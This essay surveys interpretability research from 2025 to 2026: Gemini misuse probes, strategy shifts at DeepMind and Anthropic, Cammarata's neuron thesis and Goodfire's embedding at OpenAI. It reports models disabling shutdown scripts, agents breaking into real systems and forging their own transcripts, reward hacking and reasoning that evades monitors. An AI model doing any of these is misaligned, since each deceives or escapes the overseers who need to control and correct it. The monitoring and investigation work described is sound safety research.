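The clearest case of a company using a model's internals in a deployed product is Google DeepMind's use of probes, a much simpler method than any of these. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the company's deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

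Using a second language model to check every request could double the cost of running the service if that model is as capable as the first. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed. The probes in this study came close to the accuracy of language-model classifiers that cost more than 10,000 times as much.

A linear probe gives each token a score, and the simplest version averages the scores over the whole prompt. This fails when a short harmful request is buried in a long document. Suppose that ten tokens of an attack score 9 each and the other 99,990 tokens score −1. The average is about −0.999, which is practically the same as for a harmless prompt.

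A probe can use the highest token score instead of the average, but long prompts then cause false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, about 10% of harmless prompts with 100,000 tokens will set off the alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues' probe calculates a weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

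| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Probe using ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

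The window probe did about as well as Flash on these tests, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. A different probe trained directly on long prompts had a slightly lower overall error but was 22 times as expensive to train.

Even a small rate of false alarms is a problem for a service with many users. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, the window probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they chose the probe's threshold.

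They also combined the two kinds of classifier. The probe's score determines the result when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the uncertain cases. When Flash handled 8% of requests, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Such a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

In this case, the results did affect a deployed product. The probe's advantage over a language model that reads the same text is mainly that it is cheaper to run, since the language model can detect the attacks about as well. The probes are designed to detect misuse by people, and finding a model's own hidden aims may be harder. Every classifier in the study missed some known kinds of disguised request, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

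The probes derive more from university research than from the companies' work on features and circuits. Kramár and colleagues trace the linear probe to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 at the Université de Montréal. The window probe builds on the attention probe, which learns which tokens matter most. The attention probe came from the MIT study of SAE probes, where Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used it as a baseline. Engels then helped adapt it for Gemini.

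## December 2025 to December 2026: companies turn to near-term safety work

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer treated fully explaining a model as their main goal and focused instead on existing safety problems.

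### The MRI and its critics

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei imagined a scan that would be likely to find a wide range of faults in a frontier model, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor repeats an MRI to see whether a treatment is working. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei considered this urgent because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

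His optimism came from Anthropic's attribution graphs and its hidden-objective auditing game. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the company had found at most 3% of them. He urged academics to join in, because much of the work resembles basic science and doesn't need huge amounts of computing power.

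Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued, among other things, that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind can't capture what a large model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If something that short were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation can cover the common cases but will miss the rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones.

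Hendrycks and Hiscott also thought the field's record was poor, calling the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". In a 2021 study, the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share a clear pattern, but it vanished when the researchers switched to a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to handle one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

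The size argument is strong against explaining a whole model. But a safety team often has a narrower question, such as whether the model suspected a test, and the answer to that may well be short. Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommended one way of studying internals, representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, much as probes and steering vectors do, without tracing circuits. Hendrycks had a stake in the approach because he co-authored the paper that introduced it (the one Belinkov criticised for ignoring earlier work). Later results nevertheless lent some support to the simple methods he favoured. Probes were used to monitor Gemini, and directions found by subtracting activations worked in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

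Christopher Potts of Stanford answered similar objections in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which he wrote for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He responded to the claim that neural networks are too complex to understand by arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that humans built. He said they should therefore be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

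Potts mostly agreed with the sceptics on safety. He was hopeful in the long run but wrote that he still had no success story to point to. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the flattery in the model's answers, not in its circuits or features, and OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

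Potts advised the field to do deeper theoretical work, analyse things people care about, improve more models and "diversify away from AI safety". The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which Anthropic published after his essay, comes close to the case he wanted, since behavioural tests had stopped giving clear results and examining the model's internals helped to explain why. His advice still makes sense as a precaution, because a field that also serves linguistics and cognitive science, two fields he mentions, would lose less if safety-focused donors lost interest.

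### Google DeepMind's new strategy

DeepMind's team instead tied its work more closely to safety. In September 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, the team's leader, by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team published its new strategy on 1 December.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave two kinds of reason for the change. The first was that AI had advanced, and problems that safety researchers had only theorised about had become real enough to study. Evaluation awareness, for example, had barely appeared in models before 2025. The second was the field's record, which they judged less harshly than Hendrycks and Hiscott did. They thought a network has some legible structure that drives most of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. In their view, researchers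 had made real progress on the legible structure but very little on the rules of thumb. The team couldn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, but thought it was still "far out of reach".

The team had learned this partly from its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but later decided that this had taught it little. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. The team learned much more from testing SAE probes on unfamiliar data.

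Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that stands in for a more distant goal, which they call the North Star. A project on evaluation awareness might go like this:

1. **Choose the North Star.** Developers need to know how a future model will behave in real use, even if it can recognise a test.
2. **Choose the proxy task.** Make a current model less aware that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes.
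3. **Try the cheapest methods first.** More realistic tests are the obvious idea, but models can recognise text that another language model wrote, which rules out most cheap ways of producing them. The team could think of nothing likely to beat steering.
4. **Look for ways the proxy could mislead.** The steering vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests. Steering would then cause the fault that it appeared to reveal.

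The last step matters because researchers can get very good at the wrong task. For example, a lie detector that only flags statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every lie a model tells without writing out its intention.

A proxy task can be a prediction about what an intervention will do, even one with no practical use, as long as the prediction could turn out wrong. The team counts Anthropic's hidden-objective game as an imperfect proxy task for understanding. The investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search.

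The advice to start with simple methods applies even when the simplest one doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

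That explanation may not cover other models. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers could only guess at the reason, because they have no more access to OpenAI's closed models than university researchers do.

The strategy sets a higher bar for work on the small models that many academics use. Nanda and colleagues think that results from toy models (such as the one in Nanda's own study of modular addition), tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and models with planted faults may reflect quirks that don't carry over to frontier systems. They accept that such projects can be excellent, but want a more convincing goal and proxy task before anyone starts one.

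They think the approach also suits people outside the companies, because simple methods need less computing power and engineering. They advise spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate, and looking for questions that few people have studied. In late 2025 they thought it was much easier to make a difference by studying models that reason at length than by studying SAEs. They warned against well-known topics, such as emergent misalignment, because many other people would have the same ideas. This advice is sensible for a student with one graphics card, but it favours whoever sees new behaviour first, usually the company that trained the model.

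### The case for curiosity

A commenter named Richard objected that this kind of planning drives people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone before they had the theories, and that it would have been even worse if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. He thought much of AI safety research had stopped even trying to solve the main problem.

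Others on the thread disagreed. One thought the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. Richard answered that the field's early researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that with deep learning the field had put this aside for results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to find a version of history that fits one's theory.

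Nanda and colleagues had expected the objection and thought it might be right. They disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. They argue that the next person to join should take the pragmatic approach, because researchers enjoy following their curiosity and the field probably already has too much undirected work relative to its value. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task on which the findings make a difference. Someone who finds none can extend the time once.

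This reply depends on how many people already work from curiosity, which the DeepMind team concedes is hard to judge. The strategy paper's best example, the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 that it opens with, also complicates the argument because it came from curiosity-driven work. Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic ran those experiments. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries different approaches until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind researchers think his team is unusually good at this, and they don't expect the same freedom to suit most of their readers.

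*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, makes a different criticism of the strategy. It argues that pragmatic researchers must compete with behavioural methods, which avoid the extra work of studying internals, so their work survives only if it beats the baseline, even if it explains nothing. The post recommends committing either to understanding models or to improving the measured result. But the two aims can overlap. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California in Haiku's internal representations and got "Sacramento", they tested their understanding of the model by measuring a change in its output.

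### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic announced its own change a year after DeepMind. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing how models think.

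One reason companies turned to near-term safety work is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of a model's reasoning appears in its text, someone who reads only the text will miss more problems. Anthropic therefore wants better monitors that read activations, to use on models during training and after release.

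The team's other reasons are that it wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations and that it spends a lot of time investigating incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

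Anthropic looked for more cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found none as serious. Text searches like this can find an incident easily, but they are less useful for determining what the model believed when it acted. Lindsey expects interpretability to help with that.

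The team still does basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise from their training, but no longer mainly by breaking them down into small parts. The Jacobian lens, for example, lists concepts that a model is ready to put into words but doesn't explain the circuit that produced them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released an improved version in October.

The two companies now agree on the goal but differ about where to begin. DeepMind's researchers start with a model's written reasoning because it is convenient and often sufficient, as it was for the shutdown experiment. If Lindsey is right about where models are heading, written reasoning will be sufficient less often, and methods for reading activations will more often be worth using.

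An incident in July 2026 gives both views some support. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened, mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The agents had researched how to forge or delete their transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations would have been a useful second record, but by the time of the investigation neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the main model involved.

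Henry thinks immature tools are part of the reason no one read the model's internals. He quotes the DeepMind team's own statement that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models that act as agents and reason at length. But he also quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. If so, the attack could have been stopped without looking inside the model.

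### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on circuits in InceptionV1, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the field's history. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. They had accepted the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and concluded that they had to untangle a network with something like an SAE before they could study it. He now thinks he and others misread the original evidence.

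That evidence was the car detector whose signal seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons in the next layer. If the network were storing "car" there to save space, later neurons should read the combination back out, but Cammarata found none that do. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published one.

He also retrained InceptionV1, which originally had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. He kept the training data and model size the same but adopted later architectural improvements, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger model had several.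 Superposition would instead predict that a network short of neurons starts combining unrelated things.

The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

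He thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one meaning that expanded. For example, one neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron's meanings were unrelated.

Jacob Hilton estimated in Newsroom America that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His estimate points to a gap in Cammarata's argument, since a researcher may be able to name every neuron and still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and on what qualifies as one job. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

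Earlier results suggest further tests. The BERT neuron's pattern vanished on new data, so descriptions need checking on text that wasn't used to write them. The Bristol study found that features in networks with random weights could also be easy to describe, so a version of Qwen with random weights would be a useful comparison. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers trained networks to use very few neurons at a time, and the neurons still had several meanings, so being right about superposition would not be enough to show that each neuron has a single meaning.

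Cammarata's argument has some independent support. On the MIB benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than neurons for locating a step in a model's calculation, so even neurons that aren't perfectly clean can be at least as useful as the features meant to replace them.

### Goodfire goes inside OpenAI

According to The Information, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Its article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research as the companies discussed an acquisition or a partnership.

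Goodfire was also doing near-term safety work by September, when its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) announced probes that detect when an agent is exploiting errors in its scoring. It says that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that the probes are efficient enough to monitor models in real time. Goodfire presented the July break-in as a stark example of the problem, because the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on a test. One of the 18 authors is Atticus Geiger, who developed causal abstraction at Stanford.

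On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from inside the company. Under the protocols, the assessors have a secure place to work on site, can talk with employees and have a way to resolve disputes. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and when the assessors may publish.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention that promise and presents the programme as fulfilling a separate commitment, the White House Accord. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

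The rules on conflicts of interest matter especially for Goodfire, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of its investors and OpenAI had considered buying it. The arrangement still gives an outside interpretability group a place inside a frontier company, which more computing power could not have provided. How much it adds to safety will depend on what Goodfire can examine and what it can publish.

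### Who still wants to explain whole models

The evidence only partly supports the idea that companies have left full reverse-engineering to universities and start-ups. Two of the largest company teams have moved away from it, and a start-up made the boldest new argument for it. However, that start-up also builds monitors and assesses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI itself tried to make whole circuits readable from input to output with its November 2025 weight-sparse transformers.

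Some university researchers are still pursuing the abandoned goal. The Fudan team is filling the gap that attention leaves in attribution graphs, and researchers at ETH Zürich have proved results about how induction heads form. But academics also led many of the tests in which SAEs performed poorly. In 2026 Barez and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues, both groups with many university researchers, pressed the field to show that its work is useful. Nanda and colleagues credit Potts, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, among others, with arguing for pragmatism before them. People at universities and in companies are on both sides of this argument, which is why the organisers of the 2026 workshop in Seoul could build a debate around it.

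The research that outsiders can attempt will still depend on the companies. DeepMind's free dictionaries made much of the recent academic work affordable, but a team that needs results within 18 months has less reason to train a trillion parameters for the next set. Without a new set, groups that want to explain whole models would have to pay for their own dictionaries or use old ones. If Cammarata turns out to be right, though, they may not need dictionaries, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has its neurons.
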